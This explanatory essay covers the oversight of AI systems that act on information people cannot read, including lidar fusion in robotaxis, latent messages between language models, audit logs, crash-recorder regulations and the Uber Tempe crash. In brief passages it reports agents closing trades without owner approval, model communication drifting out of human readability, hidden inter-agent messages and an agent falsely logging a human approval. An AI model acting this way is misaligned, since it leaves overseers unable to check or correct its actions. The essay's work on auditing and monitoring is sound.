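# How to oversee AI that senses or communicates in ways people cannot

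## What people cannot see, and what an audit has to establish

Some AI systems act on information that people cannot perceive or read. A self-driving car steers partly by laser and radar echoes, medical software finds patterns in scans that doctors miss, and language models can pass each other lists of numbers in place of words. An *inaccessible channel* is a route by which a system takes in or exchanges information that people cannot perceive or read unaided. To oversee such a channel, people need a *rendering*, a version of the machine's data made for them, such as a picture drawn from laser echoes. They also need audits, which establish from evidence how the system behaved and why.

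In 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, described on the podcast Cheeky Pint how one of the company's robotaxis detected a pedestrian hidden behind a bus in San Francisco. The car was waiting at a red light when the bus crossed and stopped, partly blocking the lane. When the light turned green, the car began to edge around the bus, then slowed and went wider, and the pedestrian came out from behind the bus. The cameras had no usable view of the pedestrian, and a person in the front seat would have seen only the side of the bus. The car's laser pulses had travelled under the bus and brought back a faint, noisy reflection of moving feet.

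In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The models made every deal by messaging each other, without going back to the owners for approval, and one employee ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The messages were in English, and in the market whose deals counted, anyone in the office could read them on Slack, the company's chat platform. The channel was accessible to people but unattended. The marketplace therefore needs someone to read the messages, or a rule that holds each deal until the owner agrees, rather than the rendering that the robotaxi needs.

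### From echoes to a list of objects

Lidar measures distance by firing a laser pulse and timing its reflection. The distance is the speed of light multiplied by half the round-trip time, d = ct/2, so a reflection that arrives after 100 nanoseconds came from a surface about 15 metres away. Millions of these measurements a second produce a *point cloud*, a three-dimensional scatter of dots in which a person can usually make out cars and cyclists. Lidar supplies its own light (Waymo, 2026), so it works at night as well as by day.

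Radar does the same with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but fog, snow and heavy rain disturb it much less. The change in the echo's frequency also shows how fast an object is moving towards or away from the sensor.

*Sensor fusion* combines these readings, and the cameras', into one estimate of the surroundings. In the textbook design, software aligns the sensors' data in time and position, finds candidate objects in each sensor's data, matches the candidates that seem to be the same thing, and tracks each one over time. The result is an object list that gives each object's type (such as pedestrian), position, size, direction and speed. Matching lets one sensor correct another. Waymo (2021) gave the example of a camera detecting a stop sign that lidar helps to identify as a reflection in a storefront.

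According to Dolgov, Waymo's current cars combine camera, lidar and radar data into one joint estimate, rather than forming a separate estimate from each sensor and comparing them. Each sensor has its own encoder, a neural network that turns raw readings into numbers, and a single system uses all the numbers to form the estimate. Engineers supplement these learned features with a structured layer of objects, roads, signs and speed limits. An auditor of this joint design may find no record of which sensor detected a pedestrian, whereas the textbook design keeps one.

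Building cars that use only cameras would solve only part of the problem. An auditor could look at the pictures, but the car would still turn them into learned features that the auditor could not read. Waymo also argues that camera-only cars are less safe. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports the company's finding that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with one or more removed. Fortune (2025) describes a Waymo video in which lidar had detected people about to enter the road when the cameras had not. Both pieces of evidence come from Waymo, which chose the video and is arguing against Tesla, a rival that uses only cameras.

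### Messages between machines

A vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) message is a short radio broadcast of a car's position, speed, heading and braking, typically sent ten times a second to any equipped vehicle in range. The format is public and anyone with a receiver can decode the messages, but drivers never see them.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a language model inside software that repeatedly plans a step, acts through a tool and observes the result. Agents reach their tools and each other through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are fixed formats for requests between programs. An API call between agents is therefore usually structured text. A purchasing agent might send a supplier's agent an item number, a quantity and a price ceiling, and get back an offer. People can read such calls if they have access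 to them, but the paper counts communication that drifts until people can no longer read it among the failures to plan for.

A language model converts words into long lists of numbers (vectors), called *activations*, and produces new words from them, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. One model can also send such a list directly to another as a *latent message*. *Beyond tokens* (2026) puts the content of one token, a word or piece of a word, at about 15 bits, roughly a choice among 33,000 possibilities, and that of a single internal vector at about 40,000 bits. The larger figure is the vector's capacity, and a receiving model may use only a little of it.

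### Three kinds of inaccessible channel

An auditor's options for overseeing a channel depend on whether they can get its data and how much is lost in converting that data into a form people can perceive.

People can render some data almost without loss. Software can draw a point cloud, which is a table of coordinates, from any angle, and it can display a V2V broadcast as a row of readable values. Any remaining loss comes from whoever prepares the picture. For example, a filter that removes stray points might well have removed the feet under the bus. An auditor should therefore ask for the raw numbers along with the picture.

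Translating learned features and latent messages always loses some information, because nobody has a dictionary for them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that trains one model to describe a vector in English and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The reward increases as the rebuilt vector gets closer to the original. The descriptions carry real information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify things such as an essay writer's native language. The model did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself under almost every wording of the question.

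The descriptions also often contain invented claims. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that a good reconstruction does not rule this out, because a description can contain enough information to identify the right vector and still be wrong about what the vector does. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that with more training under the standard method, the explanations became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also included more unsupported detail. An auditor can use such a description to decide what to investigate, but cannot rely on it as an accurate account of what the vector represents.

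The remaining kind is encrypted or proprietary data, which is withheld from the auditor. Auditors usually need a key, a contract or a court order to read it, because better analysis seldom helps. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, describe a bank that uses agents to take on new clients, where the records of the agents' actions are held by several parties who do not share them. A company can also hand over every record but withhold the machine itself, and access to the machine matters just as much.

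The bus in San Francisco fits this scheme awkwardly. Lidar points are the model case of data that people can render without loss, but even a complete rendering does not guarantee that an expert will understand it. Dolgov had all the points, yet he could not make sense of the log at first and suspected noise or coincidence. On a screen, the feet were a few specks under a bus. A neural network had used learned features to turn those specks into a probable pedestrian with a predicted path. For anyone outside Waymo, the whole log counts as withheld. The same event therefore falls under all three headings, depending on the stage of processing and on who is asking. The sorting works for one stage and one auditor at a time, but is misleading as a label for a whole system.

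### Four questions, and why a log cannot answer the last

| Question | In the bus case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system receive? | Faint lidar returns from under the bus | Raw sensor data |
| What did it conclude? | A pedestrian was probably there, moving a certain way | Object list with times |
| What did it do? | Slowed and went wider | Commands, checked against the car's motion |
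| What would it have done had the input differed? | Unknown until someone removes the returns and runs the software again | An experiment |

At best, an auditor can learn from a log what input the system received, what it concluded and what action it took. But the operator may have discarded the raw data, and the conclusion may have existed only as a vector. A record of a command also does not show that the command took effect. In *Audita*, a proposed audit system for groups of agents and robots, Du and Chen (2026) simulated pairs of accidents with bit-for-bit identical records. In one accident of each pair, a second command took physical effect, and in the other, a lockout stopped it. Every method that read only the transcript gave both accidents the same verdict. Du and Chen add that ordinary debugging logs do not establish who wrote an entry, in what order the entries came, or whether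 any are missing.

Even a perfect log cannot show what a car would have done under different conditions. A car built to slow when lidar picks up feet under a bus and a car built to slow when a bus has stopped in the lane would behave identically in the San Francisco scene, where both conditions held, and the inputs and actions in their logs would match. Without the feet, only the car that reacts to buses would slow. Collecting more logs is of limited help because pedestrians tend to turn up around stopped buses. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites the general theorem, which Bareinboim and co-workers proved in 2022, that for almost all causal models, observation alone does not determine what would happen under a change. An auditor who has the software can do better, but only by doing the experiment of running it on the changed input.

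Bazzani and Mossing ran a small, clean test of whether a misleading cue caused a model's wrong answer. They showed Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square beside the right answer in the first 30 and beside a wrong answer in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and checked whether the answer changed. Although their own tool reads the model's internals, they scored it against the results of these re-runs. They also cite a finding that several such tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting the effect of editing a prompt.

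As an experiment within Project Deal, Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once and varied which model represented whom. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when the weaker model sold it and for $65 when the stronger one did. Participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Even a careful reading of the $38 conversation would not have revealed that the stronger model got $27 more for the bike.

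Experiments on vehicles usually take place in a simulator. Waymo's *Beyond the bike lane* (2021) describes re-running real scenes with a cyclist added or with the cyclists moving faster. The same method could test the bus case by deleting only the returns from under the bus and checking whether the car still slows. Dolgov's explanation fits the sensor data, but he did not mention a test of this kind, and until someone runs one it remains a good hypothesis. For messages between models, *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) proposes giving the receiving model either the message meant for its task or one meant for another task. If it succeeds equally often with both, the content did not matter.

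Such experiments can require many simulation runs. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) allowed its methods 100 to 400 runs to find, for a single failure, a similar scene in which the system passes.

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) poses formal what-if questions about a car's decision history and leaves the choice of scenarios to a human investigator. It acknowledges that without a model of the surroundings, nobody can tell how the world would have changed after the altered moment. Where no realistic simulator exists, *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) uses prior knowledge of similar agents, and says that no meaningful what-if claim is possible without such a comparison group. Lack of access to the system itself also limits what-if claims. Du and Chen get exact re-runs only with fixed model weights, fixed random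 seeds and one job at a time. With closed models on a company's servers, they can only repeat the run many times and report a confidence interval.

Public accounts of accidents often combine recorded facts with estimates of what would have happened under different conditions. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) describes a car that struck a young pedestrian in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, which a recorder can confirm. The company compared this with a contact speed of 14 mph for a human driver, but that figure comes from a model and depends on it. The comparison also changes only the driver and keeps the scene the same. An auditor would also want to know what the same software would have done if the pedestrian had appeared half a second earlier.

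### Logging, monitoring, explanation and investigation

Logging records events as they happen but doesn't evaluate them. It also costs money, and Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical for their bank to keep every model call, reasoning step and tool use.

Monitoring examines the data while the system runs, so that a person or a program can step in quickly. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours before anyone caught it. They also report that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of live checks from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier analysis only on what the light check flagged.

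An explanation is a claim about why the system acted, whether it comes from an engineer, a decoding tool or the system itself. It usually implies an answer to the what-if question, which makes it testable. If the car slowed because of the feet, then without the feet it should have driven on, unless another signal alone would have slowed it.

After something goes wrong, investigators study the logs, test possible explanations by experiment and work out who or what contributed. They must also be able to conclude that nobody was responsible, which is hard to do from the logs alone. Du and Chen gave language models the logs of simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible. The models named someone every time, even though "none" was offered as an answer.

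## Deciding what to record

Engineers decide which data a system keeps, and for how long, long before a car hits somebody or an agent pays the wrong supplier. Nobody can collect the missing data afterward. Engineers can best make these choices by working back from the four questions an audit has to answer, the last of which requires running the system again on a changed input.

Vehicle regulators have worked through these choices in unusual detail. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards, WP.29, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries whose authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries such as the United States,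 where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Both require a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), a recorder for vehicles that an automated driving system (ADS) can drive.

Neither text binds manufacturers automatically. The United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, which takes effect only after that period and only if no more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter wait of about a month. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road-safety regulator, each country must start its own process to bring some or all of the global regulation into national law. An auditor working in December 2026 can use the UN rules as a benchmark, but cannot yet fault a car for breaching Regulation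 185.

### Which stage of processing to store

A driving decision passes through four stages that a recorder could save: the raw signal, the list of detected objects, the plan and the action. Saving only the later stages takes less space but leaves an auditor with less to check them against.

Suppose a lidar produces 1.3 million points a second and each point takes 16 bytes, enough for three coordinates and a brightness. That comes to about 21 MB a second, or 75 GB an hour. A 14-second window takes about 290 MB. Suppose the software also tracks 100 objects, uses 100 bytes for each and records the list ten times a second. The object list then takes 0.1 MB a second, or 360 MB an hour, which is a little more than 14 seconds of lidar data.

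An object list holds only what the software detected. An engineer might understandably keep the list and drop the points, but if the software overlooked a pedestrian, the list shows an empty road, and an auditor who has nothing else will conclude that the car behaved reasonably. The raw signal is the only one of the four that can expose the omission. It is also the only one that supports the experiment in the San Francisco bus case, which requires deleting the returns from under the bus.

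Object lists are still worth recording. Investigators of the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, could follow the software's changing classifications of the pedestrian because the test car had logged them. A recorder that keeps only the final label loses that history. In early 2026 the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK jointly proposed DSSAD wording on detected objects, and the UN working group approved definitions for them that February, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the papers of UN vehicle regulators.

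A recorder that stores only actions will show that a car braked late, but not why. Recording the plan as well lets investigators tell whether the car chose badly or chose well and failed to carry out the choice. For the action, the recorder needs both the command and the measured motion, because a command can be blocked, as in Du and Chen's cases.

Some cars use an end-to-end system, in which one network handles the whole task from perception to decision, so there are no middle stages to save. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that such systems are hard to reproduce and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. For these cars, the best option is to keep the raw input, the output and everything needed for an exact re-run, including the software version, the settings and any random seeds. Those last three items take almost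 no space, and without them 75 GB an hour of lidar is of little use for a what-if test.

Deciding what to record also includes deciding how to handle blank entries, because a missing value can mean that the car lacked the sensor, that the sensor had failed, or that the recorder had failed. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), which governs the older crash recorder in ordinary cars, does not oblige a manufacturer to fit a sensor just to fill a field. But if a fitted sensor has failed, the recorder must store the failure, which is a good rule for any log.

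Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, describe a practical way to choose what to record. TRL, the British transport research company they work for, had collision investigators sort the available data into "must haves" and "nice to haves". The team then wrote out plausible incidents and showed where each item would be needed to reconstruct them. Someone specifying a log for AI agents could do the same with a few imagined failures, such as a payment sent twice or an approval that nobody gave.

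### Continuous or triggered

An airliner's flight data recorder runs continuously and overwrites its oldest data, so it always holds at least the last 25 hours. Nobody has to predict what kind of event will matter. This is practical because the recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and control positions, which take up little space. At 1,024 twelve-bit values a second, a common rate for modern recorders, 25 hours of data takes up about 138 MB. The lidar described above would produce that much data in under seven seconds.

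Cars therefore use triggers for the bulky data. A trigger that only started the recording would miss the approach to the crash, so the recorder constantly refills a short temporary buffer. When the trigger fires, the recorder copies the buffer into permanent memory and keeps recording for a set time. Regulation 160 calls filling the buffer "capturing" and saving the data to permanent memory "recording". If the crash cuts the power before the copy is complete, the buffer is erased and any data not yet copied is lost.

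The DSSAD combines both methods. It keeps a sparse running log of time-stamped events, such as the ADS switching on or off, the car leaving the conditions it was designed for, or a fallback manoeuvre. This log shows who was driving, and Chen and Hynd point out that in Great Britain this determines whether the company behind the ADS or the person on board is liable. Around a trigger such as a collision, the DSSAD also records dense time series that show how the ADS responded. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes these as including the vehicle's motion and sensor information.

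Images are part of the time series. An April 2026 correction to the draft of Regulation 185 made visual images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the same correction for the global regulation, and the working group accepted both. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a further amendment in May added "Mandatory" to the table in Annex 8 of Regulation 185, and the last edits before the June vote changed the data recording specifications again. The adopted annex is therefore a safer basis for testing a recorder than the April paper.

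| | Flight data recorder | Car crash recorder (Regulation 160) | DSSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it records | Continuously | Around a trigger | Events as they occur; detail around a trigger |
| Main trigger | None needed | Sudden speed change or airbag | Collision and other defined events |
| Images | No | No | 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after |
| Date and time | Yes | No | Yes |

Images give an auditor an independent check on the object list. If the images show a cyclist who is not on the list, the software missed the cyclist. Images help much less with channels people cannot sense, such as lidar. In the San Francisco case, a DSSAD triggered only by collisions would have kept no images, and even if it had, they would not have shown the feet. An operator who wants to audit what lidar contributes has to store lidar data as well.

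Triggered records also leave out the times the same situation ended well. If a file contains only collisions, reviewers can't tell from it whether a suspicious pattern is rare or routine. Saving a few randomly timed windows from ordinary driving would fix this. Ten lidar windows a week, at 290 MB each, would take less than 3 GB of storage.

### What sets the recorder off

Regulation 160 requires a car's crash recorder to store an event when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, lengthways or sideways. The recorder must also store an event when an airbag or other single-use restraint deploys, or when a pedestrian-protection system, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates.

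That threshold suits collisions between cars, but hitting a pedestrian barely slows a car. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h strikes a 75 kg person and carries them along, conservation of momentum means the car slows by 2.4 km/h, to about 47.6 km/h. Hard braking at 0.8 g slows it by another 4.2 km/h in the same 150 milliseconds, for a total of 6.6 km/h, which is still below the threshold. Unless the car has a pedestrian-protection system that fires, the crash recorder may keep no record of a collision that kills someone. Chen and Hynd give this kind of case as a reason for the DSSAD's wider range of triggers.

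Regulators and industry disagree about whether to also record near misses. The European Commission wants a trigger based on *time to collision*, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A gap of 20 metres closing at 10 metres a second gives 2 seconds. The Commission proposed a definition to the working group in November 2025 and returned in December with "Euclidean" and "predicted" versions, according to the paper lists on GlobalAutoRegs. A measure based on straight-line distance could trigger a recording for every oncoming car on a two-lane road. A measure based on predicted paths avoids that, but if the ADS itself makes the predictions, it won't record a near miss with a cyclist it failed to detect.

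OICA and CLEPA, the international carmakers' association and the European suppliers' association, filed a position paper on the trigger in October 2025. They explain their reasoning most clearly in a paper on heavy vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) summarises. They argue that triggers such as sudden deceleration are unreliable signs of a crash, and that this one fires too often for a recorder that must hold its data for several months. They would accept a trigger tied to the airbag system, or a new independent one, alongside a detected collision.

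In October 2026 the Commission presented evidence for near-miss measures from SHRP2, a large American study of ordinary drivers, covering 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, time to collision scored 0.832 at separating crashes from normal driving, and distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883. These scores are respectable for monitoring a fleet, but they don't resolve the industry's objection, because normal driving is so much more common than danger. If a trigger fired wrongly in just 1% of minutes, a car driving eight hours a day would save about five useless windows daily, or 1.4 GB of lidar. The scores also come from human drivers, and an ADS may keep different distances.

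A recorder could keep the object list for every suspected near miss, at about 1.4 MB per 14-second window on the assumptions above, and save the raw signal only for collisions and the closest calls. This would address the industry's valid concern about the cost of a sensitive trigger that saves everything. The bus case is a reason to record near misses, since a log that starts at the collision leaves out every collision the system avoided, including near misses that might have warned of the next crash.

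The question is still open. In its notes of March 2026, the working group says that near-miss events need clearer concepts and a clearer account of what they add to safety. A successor group will take over the DSSAD work and first meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs lists October 2027 as the interim milestone for the group's proposed amendments and October 2028 as the final one. The separate talks on the crash recorder have moved slightly faster in one respect. GlobalAutoRegs' *Subgroup on EDR* (2026) reports agreement on recording the 2.5 seconds before and after automatic emergency braking, though those talks also postponed a decision on time to collision.

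### The clock

Suppose two vehicles approach each other at a combined 40 metres a second. Each measures the gap between them perfectly, but their clocks differ by 0.1 second. Their records for the same timestamp will disagree by 4 metres, and an auditor who does not know about the clock difference may well wrongly blame one of the sensors.

A clock error can also reverse the order of events. Vehicles usually broadcast V2V messages every 0.1 second, so a clock offset of that length shifts the record by one whole message. A warning that arrived before a driver braked can appear in the merged record to have arrived afterward. The usual sign of a bad clock is an effect recorded before its cause, and an auditor should look for such pairs before drawing any conclusion from the timeline.

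The same trouble occurs inside one car. A lidar that turns ten times a second takes 0.1 second per sweep, so a single time stamp for the whole sweep is wrong by up to 0.1 second for some points. If the computer stamps the data when it writes them, instead of when the sensor takes the reading, it adds a delay that grows when the computer is busy. The log should record which moment the stamp refers to, what the clock was synchronised with and how large the error could be. A running sequence number also helps because it preserves the order of entries from one source even if the clock jumps.

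Regulation 160 excludes date, time and location from the crash recorder's data, which makes it harder to link the record to a person. The recorder counts from a "time zero" close to the start of the impact, so investigators can line up the records from a single collision between two cars. This works poorly for a pile-up, or when the question is what information each vehicle had before the impact. A June 2026 draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), would define a "pre-event synchronization timer".

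A recorder's sampling rate also limits what a timeline can show. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 10 metres between entries if the recorder samples twice a second, but 2 metres if it samples ten times a second. According to the March 2026 notes, the group adopted the higher rate for the updated crash recorder because regulators wanted it for reconstructing accidents, although industry objected to the burden. GlobalAutoRegs' *Subgroup on EDR* (2026) reports that regulators and industry were disagreeing about sampling rates again by June.

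Financial regulators had to join records held by different owners some years earlier. EU rules under the MiFID II directive require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time. In the United States, brokers that report to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a shared database of share and options orders, must generally keep theirs within 50 milliseconds of the national standard. Two clocks that both meet the American limit can still differ by 100 milliseconds, the same error that put the vehicles 4 metres apart. Under the European limit, the discrepancy would be at most 8 millimetres.

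The American system also requires firms to report identifiers that let regulators follow an order from one broker to the next and on to an exchange, because accurate timestamps alone cannot establish that two entries concern the same order. A company whose agents deal with other companies' agents likewise needs a stated clock tolerance and a shared identifier for each task, and it has to agree on both with its partners before anything goes wrong.

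### How long to keep it

How long a recorder keeps data equals its capacity divided by the amount it saves per day, which depends on how often its trigger fires. A 32 GB store holds about 110 of the 14-second lidar windows. That covers about two years at one trigger a week, or 11 days at ten a day. An operator that promises long retention and a sensitive trigger has to buy enough memory or send the data off the vehicle.

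Regulation 160 requires the recorder to have space for at least three events, and by default the newest overwrites the oldest. The recorder must lock an event against overwriting if an airbag or a pedestrian-protection system has fired. In cars without a one-use restraint for frontal crashes, a frontal speed change of more than 25 km/h within 150 milliseconds also locks it. Less violent events stay unlocked, so investigators have to secure the data early, before later bumps overwrite the record of a collision in a car that is still on the road.

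Aviation shows how a recording can be lost when nobody saves it in time. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but the cockpit voice recorder kept running on its two-hour loop and recorded over the emergency before anyone retrieved it. European rules already required new large airliners to keep 25 hours of cockpit sound.

For AI systems outside vehicles and aircraft, the broadest retention rule is in the EU AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation. For remote biometric identification, the log must cover the start and end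 of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Under the new dates, a provider without logs in December 2026 has a weak case to show an auditor but is not yet in breach. Anyone alleging a breach should check the dates in the current consolidated text. These articles mostly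 don't cover robotaxis and aircraft, which the Act leaves to vehicle and aviation safety laws.

Article 12 sets no sampling rate, clock tolerance or file format, and a provider could satisfy its general wording with a log that records each decision but not the input behind it. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for harms that emerge slowly. People may notice that a hiring system is unfair only when they compare a year's rejections, and by then a company that kept logs for the minimum period will have deleted half the evidence.

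### Protection against alteration

Protecting a record from tampering is useful only if the record survives the event. Manufacturers build flight recorders to withstand an hour in a fire of 1,100°C. For road vehicles, the UN working group discussed fire-resistant storage in February 2026 but did not reach a decision. The obvious alternative is to send a copy off the vehicle, but a crash can break the connection as easily as the recorder.

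Against deliberate changes, the standard tool is a hash chain. A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, 32 bytes long in the common SHA-256 standard, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The recorder computes the first fingerprint from the first entry, h₁ = H(e₁). Each later fingerprint covers the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

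where ‖ means "joined to". If someone alters entry 50, then h₅₀ no longer matches, nor does any fingerprint after it. Removing an entry from the middle or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way. An auditor checks the log by recomputing the fingerprints from the start, and the cost in storage is 32 bytes an entry.

On its own, a chain gives little protection against the log's owner, who can change entry 50 and recompute everything that follows. The owner can also cut off the end of the log, since a shorter chain is still valid. Lodging the latest fingerprint with an outsider at regular intervals guards against both. Once a regulator or a time-stamping service holds h₁₀₀, the owner cannot rewrite the first hundred entries unnoticed. EU law provides for "qualified" time stamps of this kind, and the implementing regulation on EUR-Lex calls for controls on the accuracy of the time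 source and on how the service binds date and time to the data. An owner who lodges a fingerprint once a day still has up to a day to alter new entries unnoticed.

Even a well-kept chain proves only that nobody changed the record after the outsider received the fingerprint, not that the record was true when written. The chain will preserve a record that omits a pedestrian the software overlooked, a timestamp from a clock that is 0.1 second slow, or a human approval that an agent falsely logged. Companies sometimes advertise such logs as trustworthy, or even as proof of what happened, so an auditor should ask what evidence shows that each entry was accurate when it was first written.

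Only other evidence can confirm that a record matches what happened. A motion sensor can confirm that a car braked, a bank's ledger that a payment left the account, and another vehicle's recorder where both vehicles were. The best confirmation comes from a device or an organisation that the operator does not control. A sensor that signs its own readings helps by showing that the data came from that sensor and that nobody edited it on the way to the log, but the signature will still be valid if mud on the lens has made the reading wrong.

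Privacy law can require a company to delete personal data it has placed in a chain. The usual design is to store the data elsewhere and put only the fingerprints in the chain, so that the company can delete a face or a name without breaking the chain. After a deletion, an auditor can still see that an entry existed but can no longer check what was in it.

### Who may read the record

If only the manufacturer can read a recorder, its data is effectively withheld from everyone else, however complete it is. Regulation 160 leaves retrieval tools and methods to national and regional law. The draft DSSAD guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* goes further, requiring the data to be readily available through an electronic interface that follows a public standard, whether it is stored in the vehicle or on a company's servers. The car's display would also show when someone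 had switched the ADS on or off, with access to the exact times limited for data protection.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, told NHTSA that the draft global regulation would open DSSAD data to "authorized entities" without specifying who they were, what legal process they must follow or what safeguards would prevent misuse. It also objected to showing location data on the car's screen, and warned that the recorder's data, together with safety documents and incident reports, would give people suing a manufacturer extensive evidence.

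The last complaint is partly an objection to being held accountable, so it deserves less weight than the others. But "authorized entities" does need a definition, which would help investigators as much as manufacturers. An investigator who must first establish a right to the data may lose weeks, and a recorder can overwrite its data in that time. After some robotaxi crashes, companies and officials have disagreed about what the company had to hand over. Investigators most need access to the recorded times. If they know that the ADS was on during a journey but not the second at which it handed over control, they still cannot tell who was driving at the moment of impact.

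## Reconstructing a decision from sensor logs

Investigators reconstruct a driving decision in a set order because each step relies on the one before. They first synchronize the records and list what each sensor reported. Next, they trace how the software labeled each object and predicted its path, and mark the action it planned for the car at each moment. Then they ask which change would have altered the outcome.

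The fullest public example is from 18 March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own automated driving system (ADS), and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The crash led to one of only two ADS investigations that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had completed by April 2026, according to its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. The other concerned a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) prints the main entries of the Uber vehicle's ADS log.

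### Putting the records on one clock

The investigators had the ADS log, video from inside and outside the car, data from the Volvo's own control modules, the history of a dashboard tablet and the streaming records of the operator's phone. They timed events in seconds before impact. The Volvo modules had recorded the car's motion separately, and their data agreed with Uber's where the two overlapped.

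Multiplying each logged speed by the time it lasted and adding the results puts the car about 76 metres from the impact point 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB gives 243 feet, or 74 metres. At 45 mph, a car covers the 2-metre difference in a tenth of a second, so any time worked out from the log is uncertain by about that much.

Because of a small communication delay, investigators could not tell whether the car had begun its final, gentle slowdown before the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact. The combined records did contradict the operator's statement that she had been attending to the tablet just before the crash. The tablet had logged no input from her, and her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

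Early readings of a log can change. According to the preliminary findings, which Fortune (2018) reported that May, the sensors observed Herzberg about six seconds before impact and the system recognised the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds. The final figures were 5.6 and 1.2 seconds. The preliminary list of labels began with "unknown object", the lidar's first label. The final table begins with the radar, which detected her 0.4 seconds before the lidar did and labelled her a vehicle.

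### Following the label, the path and the plan

In the table below, the distances come from adding up the logged speeds, and everything else comes from the NTSB's version of the log.

| Seconds before impact | Metres to impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Follow the route |
| 5.2 | 102 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | Follow the route |
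| 4.2 | 82 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary | Follow the route |
| 3.9 | 76 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the next lane | Follow the route |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | From 3.6, slow for a right turn |
| 2.6 | 50 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary | Slow for the turn |
| 2.5 | 48 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the next lane | Slow for the turn |
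| 1.5 | 28 | Other (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Steer around it |
| 1.2 | 22 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane | Emergency; withhold braking |
| 0.2 | 4 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane | Sound an alert and slow gently |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a *goal* assigned according to its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane usually got the goal of driving along that lane. An "other" object got no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the logged predictions alternated between her standing still and her travelling along the lane beside the car.

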